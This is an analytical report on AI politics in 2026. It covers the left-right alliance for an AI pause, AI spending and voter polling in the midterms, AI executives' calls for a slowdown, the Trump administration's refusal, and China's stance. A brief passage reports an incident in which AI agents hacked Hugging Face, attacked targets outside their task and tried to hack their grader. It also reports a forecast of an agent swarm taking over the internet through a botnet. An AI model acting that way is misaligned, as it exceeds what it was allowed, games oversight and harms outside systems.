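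Elected politicians are already more divided than voters. Casar, Beyer and Warren are Democrats, Sanders caucuses with them, and there seem to be no reports of a serving Republican in Congress endorsing a pause or a ban. Blackburn accepted a place on the Assembly's programme, but her bill is mostly about other harms, and Josh Hawley's would require testing, not a pause.

Voters often take their views on unfamiliar issues from leaders they trust. If Democratic leaders adopt the ban while Trump continues to oppose strict rules, Republican voters may come to see it as a Democratic cause. Bannon is valuable to the alliance because he can tell Trump's supporters that limiting AI companies is part of their own politics, which Sanders can't do. But his influence on the Republican legislators who would have to vote for a ban is unproven.

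### Critics of the alliance

Some of the harshest criticism comes from the socialist left. The World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) condemns Sanders, Weingarten and Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, for sharing a platform with Bannon and with Amy Kremer, who organised a rally in Washington on January 6, 2021. These critics fear that such events make the far right respectable. The usual answer, as in Sanders's apple-pie line, is that people can work together on one issue without endorsing the rest of each other's politics. That is a fair defence of a joint demand, but it doesn't settle whether the publicity helps Bannon more than the cause.

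Critics also say the alliance's members agree on too little to achieve anything. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026) describes the two men's policy proposals as far apart, and Curi makes a similar point about the Assembly as a whole. Supporters can reply that a coalition only needs to agree on the measure in front of it, but so far there is no measure the members agree on. Bannon doesn't seem to have endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, and Sanders hasn't adopted Bannon's policy on China. The alliance would look much stronger if either man accepted a proposal he disliked to get a limit passed.

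Sceptics of AI doom complain instead that warnings about superintelligence advertise the industry and distract from present harms. This criticism applies poorly to the declaration, which is mostly about present harms, but it may apply better to the safety groups that helped organise it.

The suspicion of outside funding has some basis. The Future of Life Institute wrote the declaration's preamble, hosted the Assembly and launched an advertising campaign costing up to $8 million, initially in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The institute's early supporters included Elon Musk and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, according to Reuters. Without the institute, many of these groups might never have met. But its early funding doesn't show that it serves Musk's interests today, and Public Citizen is suing companies including SpaceX, which Musk runs.

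Money is also a better explanation for the meetings than for the members' demands. Teachers' unions and Catholic bishops have their own constituencies and had their own reasons to worry about jobs and children. The prohibition on superintelligence is the demand most likely to depend on the institute, because it was the institute's cause before the alliance existed. Unions and churches could answer the suspicion by lobbying for that prohibition with their own money and staff.

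## AI in the 2026 US midterm elections

Democrats won control of Congress on November 3, 2026. During the campaign, candidates from both parties criticised data centres, and AI groups spent about $79 million on House and Senate races. Few candidates ran on an AI pause, and very few voters called AI their main reason for choosing a candidate. Americans voted heavily against data centres in local ballot measures, but there is much less evidence that concern about AI changed which candidates they voted for.

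### How important AI was to voters

The share of people who said AI or data centres mattered to their vote ranged from 1% to more than half, depending on the question. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports the AP-NORC and Gallup figures below, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports the NBC News figure. The exit poll is from CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Mills' *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) describes the event where the founder of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, gave the firm's result.

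| Poll | What respondents judged | AI or data centres | Other issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News exit poll | Data centres as a factor in their vote | A major factor for over half | Data centres were not the most crucial issue |
| AP-NORC, October 8–12 | The most important issues in their vote | AI: 35% | Economy 85%, health care 69%, Iran war 64% |
| Gallup, October 1–19 | Issues "extremely important" to their vote | Data centre construction: 30% | Iran 47% |
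| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | AI data centres: 3% | Cost of living came first |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | AI: 1% | AI came last |

The higher figures come from questions that let people call several issues important. AP-NORC's respondents named, on average, more than three of the five issues EconoTimes lists, so someone who named AI may have cared more about the economy, health care and the war. When NBC News asked for the single most important issue, hardly anyone chose data centres. AI was therefore likely to decide only a small group's votes.

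Reason argues that the 3% understates the issue's importance, because people mainly fear that data centres will raise electricity prices and could have answered "cost of living" instead. That is plausible, but worrying about electricity prices is different from supporting a pause on AI models.

Support for a policy is also a poor guide to how much it matters to voters. In late September, 86% of adults told Quinnipiac that they supported independent safety standards for AI even if these slowed development. Two weeks later, only 35% of AP-NORC's respondents counted AI among the most important issues in their vote. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence, but many of them could still have based their vote on inflation.

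No poll seems to have asked the same question about AI's importance before and after the company heads called for a slowdown in September, so the October figures can't show whether the warnings made voters care more. The warnings didn't displace older concerns, since YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reports that inflation was more important to Americans in early October than at any earlier point in its polling.

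### Whether voters acted on their concern

The CBS News exit poll does not clearly show that opposition to local data centres moved votes. Most voters who opposed one in their community backed Democrats, but most Republicans opposed one too, and they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

Those Republicans may have cared more about other issues. They may also have had no reason to switch, because many Republican candidates had turned against data centres as well. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser to Democratic candidates, said at the event Mills covered that two governors had become more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. They were Greg Abbott, a Republican who lost in Texas, and Josh Shapiro, a Democrat who won in Pennsylvania.

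Reason also cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. This doesn't show that the advertisements lost them votes. Candidates in difficult races may have been more willing to try a new issue, and Reason suggests that Democrats struggled to stand out when their opponents agreed with them.

Voters were much clearer when they could decide on data centres directly. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, as voters approved 27 that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. Democratic and Republican areas voted much alike, according to Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes. However, the votes took place where data centres were already controversial enough to reach the ballot, and the measures concerned buildings,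 not AI models.

### Who paid for the campaign

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates, accounted for most of the AI industry's spending on federal races. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and national AI rules that override state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

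Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, launched a few months later to counter it. Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, lead its nonprofit arm (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the nonprofit millions more on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because paying for a nonprofit's other work can free up other donors' money for campaigns.

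Neither network's stated aim was a pause. They mostly fought over how strictly to regulate companies that would continue developing AI.

| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| All AI super PACs, on 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
| The two main networks, in primaries | $50.7 million |
| The two main networks, on one candidate, Alex Bores | $21.3 million |
| Leading the Future, in the general election | About $10 million |
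| Meta-funded super PACs, planned for state races | $65 million |
| Advertisements mentioning data centres, all sponsors, January to early September | Over $45 million |

The primary and Bores figures are from Sledge's analysis of federal campaign finance records. The $79 million figure is from a tracker run by the writer Molly White and leaves out state races, where Meta's money would go. The last figure, from MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), includes spending by candidates and by groups with no connection to AI companies.

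The AI networks became more cautious after the primaries. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The industry's win-loss record can be misleading. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts nine losses for crypto and AI money in the first twelve competitive races called. But of the roughly $75 million on the losing side, $64 million was crypto money spent on a single Ohio Senate race. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that crypto groups also give small amounts to candidates who are certain to win, which rewards allies and raises the groups'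 win rates.

### Four races

| Race | Winner | Loser | Spending by AI groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan's 7th district | William Lawrence (Democrat), 51% | Tom Barrett (Republican), 47.7% | No large sums reported |
| Democratic primary, New York's 12th district | Micah Lasher | Alex Bores | Over $8.1 million against Bores, about $15 million for him |
| South Carolina Senate | Annie Andrews (Democrat) | Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Graham |
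| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Dan Osborn (independent) | $263,000 for Ricketts in his primary |

The race in **Michigan's 7th district** came closest to testing voters' support for a pause, because Lawrence called for one on both AI models and data centres. Lawrence, who co-founded the climate group Sunrise Movement, unseated a Republican who had won the Lansing-area seat in 2024. He called it the most expensive House race in the country and said he took no corporate PAC money. *Most expensive House race, most doors knocked* (Ellis 2026) reports that developers proposed several data centres in the area during the campaign, one of them a week before the election. Lawrence said he had made the issue "a cornerstone of our campaign".

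Lawrence won by 3.3 points. In NBC's national poll, 3% of respondents chose data centres as their top issue. If the same share of the district's voters considered AI their top issue, and all of them voted for Lawrence instead of splitting evenly, they would have added 3 points to his lead, just short of his margin. The local proposals may have made the issue more important there than nationally, so it could have been decisive. But after the election, Lawrence described his mandate in terms of housing, health care, rising costs and economic security, according to WJR's *From Organizer to Congressman* (2026). The result also doesn't distinguish support for a pause on AI models from opposition to local data centres.

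**New York's 12th district** attracted by far the most AI money. Bores had co-written New York's law on frontier AI safety, and Leading the Future tried to defeat him as a warning to other politicians. Public First spent almost twice as much supporting him. (Stan's figures for the race add up to slightly more than Sledge's $21.3 million.) Bores still finished second to Lasher, but the result was hardly a defeat for AI regulation, since Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. Voters who wanted stricter rules could choose between the two men on other grounds.

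The AI industry spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general-election race. Leading the Future's affiliates backed Graham, and Andrews called her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million, while White counts nearly $4.1 million. Graham's loss suggests the money wasn't enough to save her, and the nickname suggests it may have given Andrews a line of attack. Neither shows how many votes AI changed, because Democrats also won Senate seats that night in Kansas, Iowa and Texas, where AI groups spent little or nothing.

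Nebraska is one of the few competitive races in which a Republican with AI-related funding won. Public First supported Ricketts in the primary, but it spent a tiny fraction of the $13.5 million that crypto groups spent against Osborn, so AI probably had little to do with the outcome. Public First had a clearer success in Colorado's 8th district, where it spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican who lost to Manny Rutinel. Another group focused on AI regulation had spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in the Democratic primary.

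### Other explanations for the Democratic victory

Other factors helped Democrats more than AI did. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes most voters as exhausted and exasperated by Trump. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy.

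Even so, some observers credit anger about data centres with helping the Democrats, including Chow in TIME (*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026). Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which all have many such projects. A poll publicised after the election by Climate Power, a campaign group, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). The group has an interest in that finding, and an advantage on an issue wins votes only if people care enough about it.

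Republicans took the problem seriously too. PBS News' *how data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reports that the committee that runs their Senate campaigns called data centres a "sleeper issue" and blamed the technology industry's "toxic brand". This is evidence that campaign professionals were worried, but a committee whose candidates are struggling also has a reason to blame others.

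AI groups often paid for advertisements that didn't mention AI, which makes it even harder to interpret their wins and losses as voters' judgments of their AI policies. Alliance for a Better Future was more direct in Kansas, where it praised AI and warned that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". The Republican it supported lost, but AI groups spent only $81,000 on the race, too little for a fair test of the message.

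Researchers could interview the same voters before and after a campaign in which only one of the main candidates supports a pause. They could then see whether voters who agreed with that candidate on AI were more likely to switch parties than similar voters who didn't.

### What the new Congress means for a pause

Democrats will control the committees and the voting schedule in January 2027, so if Sanders and Casar reintroduce their bill then, Republican leaders will no longer be able to stop it by ignoring it. Lawrence's election also adds at least one supporter of a pause.

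Democratic leaders may not want a vote either, since few of their colleagues have backed a pause. Mamo opposes even a national ban on building data centres, although voters told him they felt the world was slipping out of their control.

Even if Democrats agreed on a pause, they would need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump would probably veto a pause. Unless he changes his mind or many Republicans break with him, a mandatory pause is very unlikely to become law before his term ends in January 2029.

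The new Democratic majority doesn't need Trump's signature to hold committee hearings, subpoena AI companies, or refuse to pass a federal law that would override stricter state rules. Passing such a law is one of Leading the Future's main goals. Hawley's testing bill has better prospects than a pause because it already has sponsors from both parties, but Trump could veto it too.

Limits on data centres may come sooner, because governors and state legislatures can impose them without Congress. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) predicts that the election results will bring stricter rules. New governors could restrict construction in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which are among the states building the most data centres.

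## AI company heads ask for a slowdown and the White House refuses

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking AI companies to slow down. Within nine hours, the leaders of SpaceX, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him. None of them offered to stop training new models. President Trump rejected the idea the next day. By early December, his administration had persuaded six companies to sign a voluntary safety accord but had not limited how quickly anyone could develop more capable AI.

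### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, four days before the essay, researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had done research there and at OpenAI for three years. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he thought both companies were acting irresponsibly and were preoccupied with beating each other. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his accusation that the companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

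By the next day the post had more than 115 million views. Coxon told Curi that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. This shows that he was sincere, which is a good answer to people who think warnings about AI are a form of advertising, but it doesn't show that he was right about the danger.

The resignation added to pressure that had been building since July, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. By the weekend, legislators were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session and act on AI, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

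### What Amodei asked for

Amodei had been moving towards supporting a slowdown for months. In June, Anthropic's research institute argued that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. The same month, Amodei proposed letting the government block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In September, he asked companies to slow down.

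In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for a slowdown. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because models now do a growing share of the work of building their successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That forecast rests on one serious incident and a guess about the speed of progress, though he adds that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

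His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

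Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so he was asking for a slowdown rather than a pause. He proposed no compute cap. He thinks the 2023 call for a six-month pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He believes that current models are much more informative and that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

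Anthropic could take the first step alone and immediately committed to it. The second step has a legal problem because competitors who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel. Felstead (2026) had warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would permit the companies' safety talks without requiring governments to join them. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that the EU stopped granting individual exemptions of this kind in 2004, so a US waiver might not protect the companies in Europe.

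### What the other leaders endorsed

The four statements sound more alike than they are.

| Leader | What he said on September 12 | What he committed his company to |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities | Embedded evaluators, starting immediately |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "We need to pace the frontier" | Similar access for evaluators, with details to follow |
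| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is correct, but "the details need working through" | Nothing specific |

Only Amodei and Altman promised to do anything, and they promised to accept outside scrutiny. Evaluators can report that a company is moving recklessly, but the commitment doesn't require the company to slow down in response. Musk's three words surprised many people because he had signed the 2023 pause letter but stayed out of more recent industry appeals. His words don't show which of the three steps he supports.

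Amodei wrote that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over "authoritarian regimes" allows, because projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise overtake them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who had argued in July against centralising control over AI, was not among the four.

### What the companies did afterwards

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, as it had promised. He also outlines legislation that would require companies to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also pace frontier development and set speed limits so that AI never fully takes over the work of improving itself. This proposal goes further than Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October and left out pacing. Amodei adds that the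 company has taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily.

Altman also said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. But OpenAI kept raising money and launching products. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that by the end of the month it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. On September 29 it announced a range of products meant to make AI more capable and independent. That day the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

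Companies also kept releasing new models. Google DeepMind released its fourth in seven weeks on November 18, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the same month. The companies could still have slowed down, since they may have trained these models before September or might otherwise have released even more. But no company has published a measure of its pace that would let outsiders check.

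Anthropic has reportedly paused the release of its next frontier model, which would be the most concrete sign of restraint, but the evidence is thin. A British MP mentioned the decision in a question to the Foreign Office, and the minister's reply in early December was about guardrails and the G20. Kowalski (2026) also writes that Anthropic delayed something, in *Amodei Backs an AI Pause Only if China Joins*, an article on a small technology site. If the report is true and the pause still applied in December, it must concern a successor to the models Anthropic released in November. The company could still train the model and use it internally, because the pause would apply only to its release.

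OpenAI temporarily paused its own model training in July, two months before Altman endorsed the slowdown. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced this emergency pause.

### Amodei's support for a global pause

In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". On December 6 he wrote on X that he would support a pause if it were global and verifiable and included China. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he opposed a unilateral American pause and called the chances of China joining "very low", adding "but we should try". China responded within two days, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026).

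The two statements are hard to reconcile completely. In November, Amodei gave three reasons against pausing: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and developers can build it safely. A pause that included China would remove the first reason but not the other two. Patients, for example, would still wait longer for new treatments. Either he now gives those two reasons less weight, or he thinks they matter less than the safety a worldwide pause would provide.

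His support also requires little of Anthropic for now, because he expects the condition to fail and, until it is met, he opposes the kind of pause Congress could impose, such as the one in the Sanders–Casar bill. Even so, the head of a leading AI company has accepted in principle that everyone should stop under some conditions, a position he did not take in his September essay.

### What Trump and his administration said

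Trump had dismissed fears of extinction before Amodei's essay appeared. He later spoke more favorably of safety measures but never accepted a slowdown.

| Date in 2026 | Statement or action |
|---|---|
| September 10 | Trump dismisses fears that AI could cause extinction |
| September 13 | Trump says that "whoever wins with AI wins" |
| September 14 | Trump calls fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" |
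| September 26 | The White House refuses to put the brakes on AI development |
| September 29 | Six companies sign a voluntary accord with the White House |
| October 4 | Trump announces an AI task force |
| Early November | Trump says "I don't mind guardrails" if they don't leave the US far behind China |
| November 19 | Trump tells foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" |

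On September 13, reporters at Trump's golf resort in Ireland asked him whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that the United States leads China and that he wants to keep that lead. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) also quotes him as accepting that "we can put guardrails", while blaming "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the call he rejected came from companies that build most of the models the United States is using to race China.

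Other Republicans were a little more receptive. According to the same ABC News report, Speaker Johnson wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" and proposed getting industry leaders in one room. He shared Trump's worry about losing the lead to China.

The companies got their meeting on September 29, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating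 them. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

The accord's name is misleading. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", so in official American usage the term now covers any AI, perhaps even spam filters. He has also asked Congress to write this usage into law. If it does, supporters of a superintelligence ban would have to explain that they don't want to ban all AI.

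The Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. His appointment suggests that the White House sees advanced AI as a security matter, but the announcement set no limit on AI development.

Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) and Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) describe the November remarks. Trump had moved from calling the risks a hoax to saying that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but his position on binding limits had changed much less.

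### The case for refusing a slowdown

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, has argued against a slowdown in more detail than the president. In August he mocked Amodei for wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. On the night the company heads endorsed pacing, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Axios called him a former official in mid-September and a Trump adviser at the end of the month, so his posts show how people around the president think but are not official policy.

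The administration's main argument against a slowdown is competition with China. If advanced AI will bring large military and economic advantages, the leading country can protect itself and its allies and has more leverage in negotiating rules. A country that gives up its lead may never get it back. No existing system could assure the United States that China had slowed down too.

Amodei accepts much of this, and it tightly limits his own plan. Suppose American developers are 12 months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The Chinese developers would catch up after 24 months, and the slowdown would have delayed the most advanced models by 12 months, the size of the original lead. So the "extra year or two" Amodei wants would use up one or two years of lead, unless China also slowed down.

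Two things could reduce how much of its lead over China the United States would lose by slowing down. Chinese developers learn from American models and published methods, so they would probably slow down somewhat if American progress slowed. Tighter controls on chip exports could hold them back further, and Amodei wants Washington to keep those controls. But an official who thinks the lead is only a few months, or who doesn't trust estimates of it, can reasonably refuse to give up any of it.

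The administration can also argue that detailed rules would be premature because AI changes quickly. A law that Congress passed during a scare could burden small developers for years, and Sacks adds that the largest companies would help write it. On this view, the government should encourage growth, let companies compete on safety, and intervene only when a particular model looks dangerous.

This reasoning is weakest on loss of control. Trump suggested that winning the race would help with AI's risks. Winning would help against a hostile country with better AI, but not if the winner couldn't control its own models. A lead gives American developers time to solve that problem only if they are willing to give up some of the lead by slowing down. The argument about China applies only to a slowdown by the United States or its allies alone, not to a verifiable pause that China joins, which is the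 only kind Amodei supports.

### The government's controls on releases

The administration has intervened in the AI industry more forcefully than its statements suggest. In a June 2026 executive order, it called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release, and said that the order did not require licences. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

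Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice. A company that has seen the government take a competitor's models off the market will probably not treat a request for early access as optional.

Outsiders can't tell what standard a model has to meet. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) found in August that many details of the process were confidential. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November. This secrecy weakens the argument that regulation would burden companies, because they could at least plan around published rules, while officials can change a confidential process from one model to the next.

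The administration's actions are more consistent if it aims to control who gets American AI rather than how fast Americans build it. Keeping a dangerous model from foreign users can help preserve the US lead, while limiting training would shrink it. But the June withdrawals undercut any claim that the government lacks the power to act quickly or opposes interfering with AI companies in principle.

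### Why controlling releases doesn't slow development

A release control applies to a model that already exists, so the developer can train the next one while officials examine the first. If the government held every model for 30 days, the public would get each one a month later, but the time between models and the pace of progress would stay the same.

The developer can also use an unreleased model itself, including to build better AI, which is Amodei's first worry. The Hugging Face incident, his second worry, began in a test environment, so a rule about releases would not have prevented it.

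Release controls could still slow development indirectly. Anthropic's two models were unavailable for 19 days, and a longer ban would deprive a company of the revenue it needs for new chips. Investors might also put less money into models that the government could withdraw. But these effects are uncertain, and a rich company could withstand them for a long time. A compute cap would limit development more directly because it applies before a training run begins.

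The Biden administration's best-known measure was an executive order from October 2023. It did not cap compute, but it required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. Because the order covered planned and ongoing training, officials would have learned about a model earlier than they would from a check before release. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. If it were still in force, it would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026, based on what Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed in December about their training compute.

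### Are the companies acting in their own interest?

Critics on the left and right suspect that the company heads want rules that protect their own position, known as regulatory capture. Sacks said that if OpenAI and Anthropic didn't slow down voluntarily, their statements would prove to be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that the power to block unsafe models that Amodei proposed would hurt open-source developers, who publish models for anyone to download. These developers may find it harder to pass a safety test because they can't withdraw a model or monitor its use once people have copies.

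In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. Basu describes a leaked Anthropic prospectus that sets out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion.

The design of Amodei's plan gives this suspicion some support. Limiting every company to the same rate of progress would keep them in their current order, with Anthropic near the front, while a ceiling on capability would let competitors catch up. In his second step, Amodei proposes limits on the rate, and he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without "sacrificing commercial advantage". That would reassure his investors, as well as anyone who hoped to keep a lead.

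Amodei replied to the accusation of regulatory capture in August, before his essay. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he said that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that disadvantage frontier companies, and that whether regulation helps incumbents depends on what it contains. The omission of pacing from the company's draft bill weakens his defence, because pacing would have constrained frontier companies most, although its return in the November essay supports him.

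Some of what the companies did is hard to explain as pure self-interest. Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators work in its offices and publish what they find, which could embarrass it while it tries to attract shareholders. OpenAI was losing ground to Anthropic, so a limit that froze their relative positions would not obviously help it. Delaying its share sale may also have hurt OpenAI, although the $30 billion it sought privately makes the harm look smaller. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems because companies have to disclose serious risks to investors.

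The evidence is consistent with Amodei and Altman acting out of both real concern and commercial caution. They accepted scrutiny that did their companies some harm, but neither has shown that his company gave up a measurable amount of progress. A proposal can be both self-serving and good policy, so legislators still have to judge whom a particular rule would restrain.

Sacks's dare is only partly fair. Each company could slow down alone, but it would lose customers to the others and might barely change how soon somebody builds a dangerous model. A joint slowdown would address that problem, but antitrust law may forbid it. Granting the waiver Amodei requested would therefore be an easy way for the administration to test the companies' sincerity. If they were allowed to agree on a slower pace and still didn't, Sacks would have much better evidence for his charge.

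## China's official position

The Chinese government wants AI to stay under human control, but it has not endorsed a pause, a slowdown or a compute cap. On December 6, 2026, Dario Amodei said he would support a verifiable global pause that included China. Two days later, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China would agree to a coordinated slowdown. The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, neither accepted nor rejected the idea.

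### What Chinese policy requires

China set out its international position in the Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan supports shared safety standards, risk testing and closer management of riskier systems. It also calls for faster construction of data centres and computing power around the world, especially in developing countries. It proposes no cap on individual training runs, although governments could adopt one while still expanding computing power.

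At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. It would mainly coordinate national rules and widen access to AI, not inspect data centres or license training runs. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) includes a September question from a reporter who mentioned the organization's recent creation, so China seems to have founded it that year.

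China's domestic rules are stricter than American federal law, but they mostly concern what reaches the public. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to people in China have had to keep its output consistent with "core socialist values". If a service could sway public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms. The rules exempt developers who don't offer their models to the Chinese public, so a company can train a model of any size and use it internally.

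| Policy or statement | On safety | On development |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, August 2023 | Security assessments for some public services | No limit on training |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Risk testing and shared standards | More data centres and computing power |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, January 2026 | Risk monitoring and ethical rules | State support for research and computing power |
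| Summit outcomes, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | No limit |
| Reply on a global pause, December 2026 | Safeguards against loss of control | AI should develop for people's benefit |

Chinese officials often say AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable", but "controllable" has several meanings. In a speech to the Politburo in April 2025, Xi Jinping used it to describe AI that doesn't cause harm, and also chips and software that China can produce without foreign suppliers. Officials could also call a chatbot controllable because its answers comply with censorship rules. Only the first meaning has much to do with superintelligence, and a developer could try to prevent harm through better testing without making any model smaller.

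Xi's more recent statements are about the first meaning. At the White House in September 2026, he said the two countries had a responsibility to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control", according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). That goes further than anything Trump said there, but Xi named no measure to achieve this goal.

### The September summit

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start government talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Before the first session, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to settle only basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). A shared definition would help negotiators specify which models a cap or pause covered.

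Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. China published eight outcomes, reproduced in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The seventh created a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was due in November.

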